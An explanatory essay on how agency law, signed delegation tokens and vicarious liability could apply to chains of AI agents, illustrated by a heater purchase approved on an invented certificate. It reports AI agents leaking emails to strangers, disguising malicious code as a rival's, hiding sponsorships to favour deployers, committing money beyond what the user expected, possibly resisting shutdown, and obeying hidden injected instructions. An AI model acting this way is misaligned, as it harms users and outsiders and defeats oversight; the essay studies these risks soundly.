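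The third problem is loyalty. Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. Even without such interests, an agent may serve the commercial company that built it rather than its user.

Delegation makes each of these problems harder. Kolt asks when an AI agent should have authority to appoint a subagent, and whether it may hire a human. Researchers have had GPT-4 recruit an online worker to solve a test designed to keep bots out. Kolt also asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human who started the task. If their interests conflict, he asks whose the subagent should put first, given that the human may know far less about its work than the agent does.

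Kolt thinks the rules on consent and emergencies could help determine when an AI agent may appoint a subagent, but leaves the other questions largely open. Agency law does answer one of them, since a legal subagent must side with the principal if the principal and the appointing agent conflict. In practice, though, Gabison and Xian observed that a human overseer can often communicate only with the head agent, so the subagent may have no way to report a conflict.

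### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Principals traditionally control agents through incentives, supervision and sanctions, and Kolt finds problems with applying all three to AI agents. A share of the profits motivates a human agent who wants money, but an AI agent pursues whatever its training and instructions lead it to pursue. Developers could try to make it care about its own bank balance, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures of AI agents also result from incompetence, which incentives do not address. The certification agent probably had no motive for inventing a certificate, so a bonus for honesty would not have stopped it.

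Monitoring takes a lot of human time when agents work faster than people can read. It is also somewhat circular to have humans check systems that companies bought because they outperform humans. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they are prone to the same errors, as the experiments by Shen and colleagues showed when agents approved their peers uncritically. Even when a monitor detects a problem, someone still has to act on it.

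A principal can hold a human agent to account by dismissing or suing the agent, or by damaging the agent's reputation. Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter software. A principal can switch off an AI agent, but this may be costly if a business depends on it, and some agents may resist.

These objections are strong against disciplining software as if it were staff, but much weaker against disciplining the company behind it, which cares about money and can retrain or restrict its product. Kolt also supports liability for the companies and people responsible for unsafe agents. But companies may respond to liability by avoiding blame instead of preventing harm. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers might throw away their logs, or split a system among different companies and countries so that none of them carries much of the risk.

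### Companies with hidden influence

To hold a company responsible for an AI agent's actions, the law must account for the several companies that shape them. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals". They have lasting and extensive influence over an agent's actions, though not complete control, even while the agent supposedly acts for its user. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping agent that favours shops that share revenue with its developer. The developer arranges this through instructions and tool settings that the user never sees.

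Lee argues that agency law has no adequate way to deal with a party in this position. The developer is not the user's agent, because it has not agreed to act for the user, and it is not a coprincipal, because the user has not agreed to share the agent with it. Courts therefore lack a clear basis for imposing duties on the developer. Lee would keep agency law but adapt it, for example by reworking the duty of loyalty to account for shadow principals.

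Cheong and colleagues have deeper doubts about applying agency law to AI agents. Agency law deals with pairs of one principal and one agent, but the model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all control a typical AI agent. The companies that build an AI agent also shape its reasoning directly, whereas people can only try to persuade a human agent. Control is central to the legal definition of agency, yet the user can neither see nor change most of the control that others have over an AI agent.

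Outsiders can gain control too, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads. *Agents of Chaos* reports a case, cited by Cheong and colleagues, in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, some with bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent. In another case from the same paper, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before granting a stranger's request, but granted it anyway. Desai and Riedl, who discuss the same experiments, stress that getting the agents to misbehave often took considerable effort and sometimes failed.

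Many layers alone do not make agency law useless. Human agents also work inside organisations, under instructions that their clients never see, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that the law handles such chains by treating each link as a separate pair of principal and agent. But a human agent in the middle of a chain can refuse an improper instruction and is personally liable for obeying it. In a chain of software, only the companies that wrote the instructions can bear that liability, and the user may not know which company wrote which instruction.

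### Agency law as a list of goals

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask whether engineers can do both by other means. They agree that nobody should apply the law directly to software.

Desai and Riedl think engineers can largely limit an AI agent's authority. An agent that wants to buy something generally has to go through another company's API, an interface through which one program makes requests of another. The seller's system can reject an order that comes without a verified account and a means of payment, and a card company can often reverse a mistaken purchase. Desai and Riedl argue that such barriers may restrain software more firmly than the threat of a lawsuit restrains a person. They are also more optimistic than Kolt about monitoring, because developers can build software that reports what it does and has little ability to do otherwise.

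This argument is persuasive for unwanted purchases but does not help much with the heaters. The hotel group wanted them and could afford them, so an interface that checks identity and payment would have let the order through. Reversing the payment would recover the price of the heaters but not the shopkeeper's $1,000,000.

Desai and Riedl concede that engineers have neglected two of agency law's goals, loyalty and disclosure. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but this training does not cover conflicts of interest between the user and the company that supplies the agent, or ensure that the agent tells third parties whom it represents. Desai and Riedl want developers to add both goals to their training. Because developers can test software, a legislature could give some legal protection to companies that pass rigorous tests for conflicts of interest.

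### Ball's proposal

The policy writer Dean Ball would rely on agency law more directly. In his 2024 Hyperdimensional newsletter article, *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, he argues that nobody can foresee enough to design a complete legal framework for AI agents in advance, so judges should update agency law case by case, as they have done for centuries. Ball, who is not a lawyer, calls the idea speculative and a work in progress.

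Ball would by default treat an AI agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for what it does, including any crimes it commits on the user's behalf. The exception is an agent that "wildly" exceeds the scope of its "employment", a scope that depends on the user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests. An agent asked to book a flight would clearly exceed that scope if it kidnapped an airline executive's son to get free tickets. Ball would let arbitrators or courts decide who pays in the many cases in between, such as a badly chosen flight.

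Under Ball's rule, the hotel group in the purchasing case would answer for the decision to hire a certifier, because hiring one is an ordinary part of buying heaters. The certification company would answer for the false report, because it uses its own AI agent. The rule is quick to apply and avoids the question of whether software can be a legal agent.

Its main weakness is the word "wildly". Most mistakes are not wild, so users would pay for many errors that only the vendor or developer could have prevented. The vendor also writes the user agreement, and could define the agent's "employment" broadly enough to cover almost anything. Ball notices part of this difficulty and suggests that the developer's standing instructions might count only if the user knew about them.

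### Loyalty along the chain

An English appeal judge said that a principal can expect "single-minded loyalty" from an agent. The Restatement divides this into specific prohibitions. An agent may not take a benefit from the principal's deals, act for the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for someone else (§§ 8.02–8.05).

To test whether such a duty could work along the whole chain, suppose the hotel group wants a reliable certifier at a low price, while the vendor earns a commission from one certifier. Riedl and Desai describe a similar conflict. A user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450. The agent buys it at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user stays within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of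 loyalty.

An AI agent may put its developer ahead of its user simply by following instructions in the order the developer intended. Riedl and Desai point to the chain of command in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which ranked the instructions of the platform and the developer above those of the user. Such a ranking can be useful because it can stop a user from turning an agent against other people. But the law expects the reverse from a subagent, who must put the principal ahead of the agent in between.

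There is evidence that models favour the deployer. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models as shopping advisers. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They also promoted payday loans when the deployer told them to in the system prompt, which contains its standing instructions. They did this by leaving out information and presenting the options selectively, without openly lying, so it is hard for a user to detect.

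Conflicts between the user and the model's developer are less clear-cut. A model that refuses to help with fraud is not disloyal, because a human agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions either. But Desai and Riedl also imagine an agent that buys a record player for $350 when another shop sells an identical one for $300. It chooses the more expensive shop because that shop has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the model's training favours. The user spends an extra $50 because of someone else's values, even though the developer gains nothing.

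Kolt argues that AI agents should serve a wider range of interests than their users' alone, because an agent that served only its user could do great harm to everyone else. Desai and Riedl object that an agent with many interests to serve, and no ranking among them, may be unable to decide anything. They argue that the agent should be loyal to the user except where that would break the law.

Software cannot owe the duty, so someone else would have to. Each company could owe it to its own customer, the developer to the vendor and the vendor to the hotel group. But the developer could then keep every promise it made to the vendor and still train the model in a way that costs the hotel group money. Agency law addresses this problem among humans by making the subagent owe loyalty directly to the principal. An equivalent rule for AI would have to give the developer a duty to users with whom it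 has no contract, at least a duty to disclose conflicts of interest.

The certification company is an exception, because the hotel group is better off if that company is loyal to nobody. A certifier that tried to please its customer would be more likely to approve unsafe heaters. The company owes the hotel group care and honesty.

Even where a duty of loyalty exists, a contract can weaken it. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that US courts generally allow the parties to reduce an agent's duties if the principal consents, and that users of large online services routinely consent without any power to bargain. In some professions, legislatures have set duties that no contract can remove. California, for example, requires talent agents to hold a licence and forbids them to split fees with employers who hire their clients. No comparable rules exist for software that makes purchases. A large hotel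 group could insist on a contract that bans undisclosed commissions, but a consumer who clicks "accept" usually could not.

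## Records that show who authorised an action

The rules on delegation depend on what the hotel group authorised and whom the orchestrator appointed, but ordinary logs often show neither. Many people let an AI agent log in with their own username and password, so every system the agent enters records its actions as the person's. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warned the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that investigators then cannot tell whether the human or the agent took an unauthorised step. A log can also be deliberately false, as in Anthropic's experiment, where agents disguised malicious code as a rival's.

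Digital signatures address both weaknesses. The signer has two keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for checking signatures. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the text since.

### How a signed delegation works

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) applies such signatures to AI agents. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". It uses three tokens, which are small files that one program presents to another. A user token, issued by an identity provider such as Google, identifies the person, and an agent token describes the agent. The person then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where to check whether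 the person has withdrawn it.

When the agent contacts a supplier, the supplier's system verifies the tokens, confirms that they belong together, and checks that the request is within the permitted scope. It should act on the request only if all three checks pass.

The agent token builds on a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues to give identifiers to individual running copies of AI agents. The token may hold only a unique number, or also list the agent's abilities, its limitations and its links to other AI systems. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent can read only text, but a patient portal gives it a file that includes a specialist's video. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use the whole file. If the token had listed the limitation, the portal could have flagged the video for human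 review.

An identifier has to single out one agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a digital fingerprint of the model cannot do this, because every agent running on the same release shares it. The paper's scheme gives each agent a separate key.

South and colleagues also advise against relying on limits written in ordinary language. A model may misread a phrase such as "sensitive data", and a hidden instruction may cause it to ignore the limit. They propose having a model translate the user's wishes into exact rules about which files, websites and tools the agent can reach. The user would approve the rules, and conventional software would enforce them. A user may still miss a mistake in a long list of rules.

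### Passing on a narrower permission

South and colleagues extend the idea to agents that pass work to other agents. A project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes what the user has allowed. The accounting agent replies with the exact permissions it takes this to mean, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the project management agent approves this interpretation, and the log records it. If the project management agent approves it, though, no human has checked that the two agents understood the user correctly.

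At each step an agent should grant no more than it holds, a principle that engineers call attenuation. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe several kinds of limit that a delegation can carry besides its scope:

- A condition, for example that the agent may read a mailbox only from inside the company network.
- A time limit.
- A maximum depth. A depth of 0 forbids the agent to appoint others. A depth of 1 lets it appoint agents that may not appoint anyone in turn.
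- A number of approvers, for example two managers out of three.

A signed token doesn't update if circumstances change after the user signs it. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, therefore propose keeping current permissions in a database and checking it before every action. They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent gets access only if a human with access to the same resource started the chain of delegations, each delegation is still valid, and the agent is working in the right part of the organisation. If the human withdraws the delegation, every agent that depends on it loses access at the next check.

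This also limits the damage from hidden instructions. In Ibrahim and Li's example, an agent reads a document containing a hidden instruction to push a company's code into production. Even if the agent treats the instruction as genuine, the system blocks the push because the agent has permission only to read.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In simulated file-sharing and messaging systems, the typical check took less than 7 milliseconds, even with more than 780,000 recorded relationships. Ibrahim and Li explain how to add limits on depth and approvers but leave both out of their core model.

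Deciding what counts as narrower is harder. Reading one document is plainly narrower than reading the whole folder, but it is less obvious whether "confirm the fire-safety certificate" is part of "buy heaters". Ibrahim and Li leave such questions to whoever writes the policy. Much the same question arises in agency law about what authority an instruction implies.

### The purchasing agent's credentials

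Suppose the hotel group had used credentials of this kind. A purchasing manager signs one for the orchestrator, which signs a narrower one for each of the two agents it brings in. The table gives plausible terms for these credentials.

| | Manager to orchestrator | Orchestrator to checking subagent | Orchestrator to certification agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Buy up to 50 electric heaters for at most $5,000, including safety checks | Read the paperwork for this order; approve or reject it | Read the heaters' model number; report on the certificate; charge at most $100 |
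| Condition | Use only companies on the hotel group's approved list | Work only inside the vendor's product | Work only on this order |
| Time limit | Two days | One hour | One hour |
| Further depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Approvers | Two of three managers for any company not on the list | None | Two of three managers, if the company is not on the list |

Before starting work, the certification company's system would check the manager's and the orchestrator's signatures and confirm that both credentials cover the job, the fee and the deadline. The company does not become a subagent in law just because the token it holds is called a delegation token.

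These limits would have made the orchestrator pause before hiring the certification company. Nobody at the hotel group had chosen that company, so it presumably would not have been on the list, and two managers would have had to approve it. A depth of 0 in the manager's credential would have prevented the hiring altogether, but it would also have blocked the vendor's own checking subagent.

If the managers approve the company, nothing in the table stops a false certificate from being approved with genuine signatures. The certification agent has a valid credential, finishes within the hour and signs a report that the certificate exists. The checking subagent has authority to approve the paperwork and signs it.

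The hotel group could have stopped the order by setting a different condition on the orchestrator's authority to buy. If it had required an entry in the public register, the system would have refused the order without one, and the group would not have had to rely on staff to heed an alert. The register would have exposed the error and the credential would have made the check compulsory, but someone at the hotel group would have had to think of that condition in advance.

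Requiring more approvals is a weaker remedy. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that people who receive too many approval requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, to keep the work moving. Managers at a company whose staff ignore safety alerts may well approve an unknown certifier in the same way.

### What the record proves in court

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, separate six questions about a transaction by an AI agent: whether the agent was allowed to act, what it did, whether that met its obligation, what caused any failure, what loss resulted, and what payment or penalty should follow. Signed credentials answer the first question and, if the agents also sign their reports, help with the second.

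That alone would shorten a lawsuit over the fire, because it would be hard for the certification company to deny that its agent issued the report, or for the hotel group to deny that it authorised the purchase. South and colleagues add that businesses that can verify an agent's actual authority need to rely less on apparent authority.

Fault and causation need other evidence. To prove negligence, the shopkeeper must show that someone failed to take reasonable care, which a valid credential does not show by itself. The shopkeeper must also show that the carelessness caused the fire. A credential cannot rule out that the heaters were well made but never certified, and that the fire started in the hotel's wiring. Credentials may still help to prove fault indirectly. If the manager let the orchestrator buy heaters without a register check, the credential is a dated record of that decision.

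A signature shows that someone used a key, but not that they had authority to act. A trainee at the hotel group, for example, might have a working key but no authority to order anything. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

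Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a registry that ties every AI agent to an identified legal person. Each entry carries machine-readable legal terms, which software checks whenever the agent acts. Like the registry planned for A-corps, this would help the shopkeeper find someone to sue. The proposal is still at an early stage. Its stated limits and open questions include people who stay outside the scheme, the lack of a formal threat model and the need for empirical testing.

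de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, who work for the company Evolutionairy AI, want a neutral system to answer all six questions before money changes hands for good. The parties would agree in advance how strong the evidence must be. The hotel group could insist on a receipt from the public register, for instance, and refuse to pay on the certification agent's word alone. That would give the certification company a good reason to check.

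### Contracts made by machines

US law addressed contracts made by software long before language models. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states have adopted according to South and colleagues, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The hotel group therefore could not refuse to pay the certification company merely because no employee had seen the deal. The act uses "electronic agent" to mean any automated program that acts without human review, so the term does not make software an agent in the sense of agency law.

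Section 14 does not settle whether the hotel group or the software vendor is the party to the contract. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it resulted from that person's act. This may be proved in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. South and colleagues regard authenticated delegation as the digital equivalent of an agreed security procedure. In the purchasing case, the manager's signature would be good evidence that the orchestrator was acting for the hotel group.

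Under UETA, a party may also be able to avoid the consequences of an error if the other party ignored a security procedure that both had agreed on, and following it would have caught the error.

Other countries can draw on the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, the parties to a contract may agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out.

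Under the model law, a party also cannot rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the other side could not reasonably have expected. A certifier that received 10,000 identical orders from one hotel group in a minute would have reason to question them, but a single order for a certificate would be unremarkable.

Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, only a human can create an electronic signature, while a company uses an electronic "seal". An AI agent's signature could therefore count at most as the seal of a company that controls the signing key.

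All these laws help the hotel group and its suppliers enforce or escape their contracts, but they do little for the shopkeeper, whose claim is in tort.

### The state of official standards

NIST has not yet issued a standard for chains of delegation among AI agents. It began work on the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference announcement, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In September NIST completed general guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026). A post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

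The project itself has not got far. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre in charge, was still inviting comments in mid-November, with a draft project description yet to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

NIST notes that OAuth 2.0 and similar protocols can already identify agents inside a company and limit what they do. A draft specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry permissions along a chain of humans and agents and narrow them at each step. Consumers' agents are harder to manage, because a shop has little control over how a visitor's agent identifies itself. If the visitor has shared a password with the agent, the shop may not know it is dealing with an agent.

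### Stolen keys, unregistered agents and powerful issuers

Many current tokens are "bearer" tokens. NIST explains that these work for anyone who presents them, including thieves, and that people often leave tokens unprotected in settings files and logs. Tokens are safer if they expire sooner or if the protocol requires the holder to prove possession of a separate secret key. But an agent that found a rival's secret key on a shared server could still sign as the rival, and the forged record would look more convincing than an ordinary log.

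Someone may also replace the model behind a valid credential. Ramil and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the issuer can have it vouch for the new model. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour with its description. For example, if an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220, the system flags it. They acknowledge that an overloaded computer could cause the same delay. An unmodified agent that invents a certificate at normal speed would pass this check.

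South and colleagues' design also works for open-weight models, but anyone can download and run these models without using it. A certification company can turn away agents without credentials, which gives honest businesses a reason to register theirs. However, a fraudster can run an unregistered agent through a human's account. The credentials therefore work best among companies that want their customers and suppliers to recognise them, like those in the purchasing case.

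South and colleagues acknowledge a privacy risk if one provider verifies every transaction, because it could follow an agent from service to service and build a detailed profile of its user. For the hotel group, this could reveal its suppliers and how often it buys from them. Verifiable credentials would instead let an agent disclose only what a particular transaction requires, without a central provider. However, they are less mature and need more work to handle withdrawn permissions on a large scale.

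Whoever issues the credentials also gains power over the agents that need them. An issuer could refuse to register a competitor's agent, or revoke its credentials and shut it out of the market. Ibrahim and Li assume a central system that all the agents trust, which is realistic inside the hotel group. But the certification company would have to trust either its customer's system or an outside provider.

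South and colleagues suggest that AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as identity providers, so that users would not have to set anything up. But if the developer in the purchasing case took on that role, the shopkeeper would depend on a potential defendant for evidence of who had authorised what.

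## When the person behind an agent pays for its acts

Even with complete signed records, the shopkeeper would need a legal rule that makes someone pay the $1,000,000. The Restatement of Agency has several rules that make principals liable to outsiders for harm their agents cause. These rules apply to software only by analogy, but most proposals for AI agents borrow from at least one of them.

### Orders, approval and careless supervision

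Under section 7.04, a principal is liable for harmful conduct that it authorised in advance or later ratified, meaning that it accepted the conduct as if it had authorised it. The conduct must be a tort by the agent or something that would have been a tort if the principal had done it. The second option suits software, which cannot commit a tort. If a manager told an AI agent to post lies about a competitor, a court could ask whether the manager would be liable for posting them personally.

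This rule does not help the shopkeeper much. The hotel group authorised buying heaters but not inventing a certificate. Ratification generally requires knowing the important facts, so staff who never opened the alert probably ratified nothing. Staff who read it and used the heaters anyway may have ratified the purchase, but that is different from ratifying another company's false report.

Section 7.05 makes principals liable for their own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Gabison and Xian give the example of a shop that hires a delivery worker known for heavy drinking, who then assaults customers in their homes. This rule transfers easily to AI agents because the court judges only the conduct of people and companies. The court would ask whether the vendor tested its product and whether the hotel group supervised it sensibly. The care required depends on the risk.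 An agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday.

Gabison and Xian also consider agents that choose other agents. A person who picks an unsuitable first agent may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then picks others, Gabison and Xian think a claim for negligent supervision is more likely. For the hotel group, the issue would be whether it should have restricted the orchestrator's choice of certifiers, for example with an approved list.

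### Employees

Employers also pay for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, however carefully the employer chose and supervised them. Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent is an employee if the principal has the right to control how the agent does the job, even if the principal never uses that right. Unpaid workers can count as employees, so it would not matter that software earns no wages.

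The vendor comes closest to this kind of control over the orchestrator and the checking subagent, because it writes their standing instructions and can change them overnight. The hotel group decides what to buy and how much to spend, but not how the checking subagent reads paperwork.

An act falls outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Courts call a large departure from the job a "frolic" and a small one a "detour". A van driver who stops for coffee is on a detour, while one who drives to another city to see a friend is on a frolic. Inventing a certificate is neither, because the certification agent was still doing its assigned job, though badly. Many errors by AI agents are likewise assigned work done badly.

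More unusual behaviour is harder to classify, because the test depends on what the employee intended. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) instead proposes questions that a court could answer from logs: whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and, if the step was high-risk, whether the agent asked for confirmation.

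In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao does not treat this as a frolic, because the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. By contrast, a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm has replaced the user's goal with another.

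When an agent harms someone while on a frolic, meaning outside its assigned task, the victim has less recourse if the agent is software. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is sent to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. The user and the developer would probably not be vicariously liable, and the stranger could not sue the agent as they could a human one. Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, but this goes beyond employment law, which holds the employee liable for a frolic.

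### Independent contractors

A customer who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for injuries the contractor causes, as the Washington Supreme Court's *Stout v. Warren* (2012) confirms. The customer specifies the result, and the contractor decides how to achieve it. The fire-safety certification company fits this description well, so neither the vendor nor the hotel group would normally pay for its mistake.

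A customer is still liable for its own carelessness, for example in choosing the contractor. It may also be liable if it should have known that the work was especially dangerous. The New York Appellate Digest (2026) quotes a version of this rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. These create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care, which looking up a certificate does not.

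Some duties are also "nondelegable", meaning that a person who hires someone else to perform them remains liable if the work goes wrong. Such a duty can come from a statute, a regulation, a contract or judge-made law, according to a California jury instruction (Justia, *CACI No. 3713. Nondelegable Duty*, 2004). If fire-safety law imposed one on hotels for the benefit of their neighbours, the hotel group could not escape liability by blaming the certification company.

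Yao would extend the contractor exemption to users who give an AI agent a broad goal and let it choose the means. Liability for risky means would then fall on the developer or deployer. But a user who could have set a spending limit arguably had the right to control the means, and that right is enough to make a human worker an employee. Yao's rule could also reward users for supervising less. Yao would partly address this by reducing compensation for users who knowingly gave an agent blanket power to make contracts.

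The American Law Institute is revising how it draws the line between employees and contractors. A 2025 draft in its *Torts* series restates both definitions and the nondelegable duties. The institute's members approved the draft, subject to amendments, and it may be cited as the institute's position until the official text appears. A separate institute project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, was still in draft in June 2026.

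In Germany, an employer can escape this kind of liability under section 831 of the Civil Code by proving that it chose and supervised the worker carefully. In England, an expert group consulted until February 2026 on a draft statement about harm caused by AI. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the draft is based on the premise that AI has no legal personality, and one of its questions is whether anybody can be liable without fault.

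### The economic case for making employers pay

The standard economic explanation of vicarious liability comes from Alan Sykes's 1984 article *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*. When a worker cannot afford to pay damages, the worker has too little reason to be careful and the employer does not bear the full cost of its business. Making the employer pay can correct both problems if the employer can influence how the worker behaves.

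Suppose each driver at a delivery firm has a 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 accident, an expected loss of $1,000. A $400 training course would halve the risk, saving $500 in expected losses. A driver with only $5,000 to lose faces an expected loss of $50 and would save $25 by taking the course. The driver won't pay for it, but an employer who is liable for the accidents will. If no course existed, the employer would still face an expected cost of $1,000 per driver and might run fewer vans.

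An AI agent has no money and isn't deterred by lawsuits, so the case for making someone else pay is even stronger. But while a typical employer can choose, instruct and monitor the worker and also pay for the damage, several companies share these abilities when the worker is an AI agent. The table applies the test to the purchasing case.

| | Can choose | Can instruct | Can monitor | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
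| Hotel group (user) | The product, but not its subagents | Task, budget and approvals | Orders and alerts | Probably, perhaps through insurance |
| Vendor (deployer) | The model, the checking subagent and which outside agents are available | Standing instructions for its own agents | Every step inside its product | Depends on its size |
| Developer | Which companies may use its model, if it hosts the model | General behaviour, through training | Use of the model on its own servers | Usually, if it is a large company |
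| Certification company | Its own agent | Its own agent's instructions | Its own agent's work | Uncertain if it is small |

The vendor most resembles an employer of the orchestrator and the checker. A bank that builds its own agents on a licensed model would also closely resemble an employer, but a consumer who uses an agent to book flights would be a poor fit.

A developer that releases an open-weight model has much less control. Ramakrishnan compares it to a charity that gives a young person job training. The charity is not liable if the trainee later commits a tort while working for someone else. The developer could still be negligent if it releases a dangerous model without safeguards, but it would then be liable for its own conduct.

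### Two links down the chain

Gabison and Xian describe a chemical factory that hires a security firm, Acme. Acme's AI agent detects an intruder and asks another company's AI agent for aerial pictures. That company sends a drone without any human taking part in the decision. The drone goes out of control and falls on a passer-by's car.

Under the rules for human workers, the factory owner would probably not be vicariously liable, because it bought a security service and did not control how Acme provided it. Acme bought pictures from a drone company that controls its own drones, so the drone company would pay, unless one of the others had been careless or an exception applied. If Acme had operated the drones itself, Acme would pay, even though the factory owner's position and the chain of messages between AI agents would be much the same.

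The number of links therefore matters less than where one company's control ends and another's begins. In the purchasing case, the checking subagent and the certification agent are both two links from the hotel group, but the vendor is the natural party to pay for the subagent's mistakes, and the certification company for its own agent's.

Gabison and Xian warn that holding only the orchestrator liable gives nobody a reason to improve the subagents. This is a good argument when the subagents belong to other companies, but much weaker when the vendor liable for the orchestrator also controls the subagents. Gabison and Xian add that each extra agent should bring enough benefit to justify the liability it adds.

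They also consider what courts might do if nobody can reconstruct what happened inside a group. A court could infer negligence from the accident itself, as courts sometimes do when that kind of accident rarely happens without it. If groups of agents harmed outsiders often enough, courts might classify their use as a risky activity and impose strict liability. Courts could also hold several companies liable together, which the next section covers.

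### Judging people by how they use the software

Some legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer knew or intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that a company might escape such rules by replacing people with software, which has no intentions in the human sense. They propose that courts either presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions or judge its use by an objective standard such as reasonable care. In either case, the people and companies behind the program would pay.

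Ayres and Balkin argue that the usual reason for making liability depend on a person's state of mind does not apply to software. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. A stricter rule might frighten people out of speaking, a concern that does not apply to software because it has no fear. They conclude that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not generally lower anyone's duty of care.

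In one of Ayres and Balkin's examples, a user asks a language model to list someone's crimes and the model invents several. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the companies that trained, adapted and offered the model had taken reasonable precautions, such as testing and filtering, rather than compare the model with a careful journalist. Each company's duty would depend on its role. A user who publishes the list has a duty to check it, although that duty may become less strict once false answers are rare. Their approach would count against the hotel group, whose staff had a specific warning about the certificate.

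However, their phrase "objective standards" covers both negligence and strict liability, and they do not fully choose between the two. They write that people who use AI should be responsible when its risks cause harm, which would make even a careful hotel group pay. But in the defamation example, liability depends on reasonable care.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) give courts a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They argue that attributing conduct this way achieves the practical aims of AI personhood without making the software a legal person.

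### Treating the software as an employee

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that an employer's liability for its employees' acts is a better model for AI than the law on products, animals, slaves or "electronic persons". Ramakrishnan describes such proposals as making users and developers pay whenever an AI system does something that would be a tort if the system were a legal person. Lior expects this approach to compensate victims and give the industry a settled rule under which it can keep developing.

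Mihailis Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023) limits the idea to companies that have substantial control over an algorithm and gain substantial benefits from it. They would be liable for it as they are for human employees, so they could not shed liability by replacing staff with software. Brady's *Beyond Respondeat Superior* cites a 2025 survey in which almost 40% of companies aimed to replace part of their workforce with AI. Under Diamantis's test, the vendor would probably "employ" the orchestrator and the checker. The hotel group benefits from them too, but a court might find that it has too little control over them.

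Under both proposals, the company that pays cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. But the victim still has to show that the software behaved wrongly, and Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide this consistently. One suggestion, which Diamantis has also explored, is to compare an AI system's error rate with a baseline, such as that of competent professionals. This becomes circular once the professionals use the same system. If nearly every fire-safety certifier relied on one model, the model's error rate would be the professional average, and it could never count as negligent. There may also be no sensible comparison group for a general-purpose agent that runs a house and accidentally burns it down.

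Asking whether the software was careful can also distract from a company's own mistakes. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because of an error in a database its developer supplied. If the model reasonably relied on the database, it was not "negligent", so the developer would not be vicariously liable. The same could easily happen with a group of agents. The checking subagent may have reasonably relied on the certification agent's report, even though the vendor was careless to build a product that never consulted the register.

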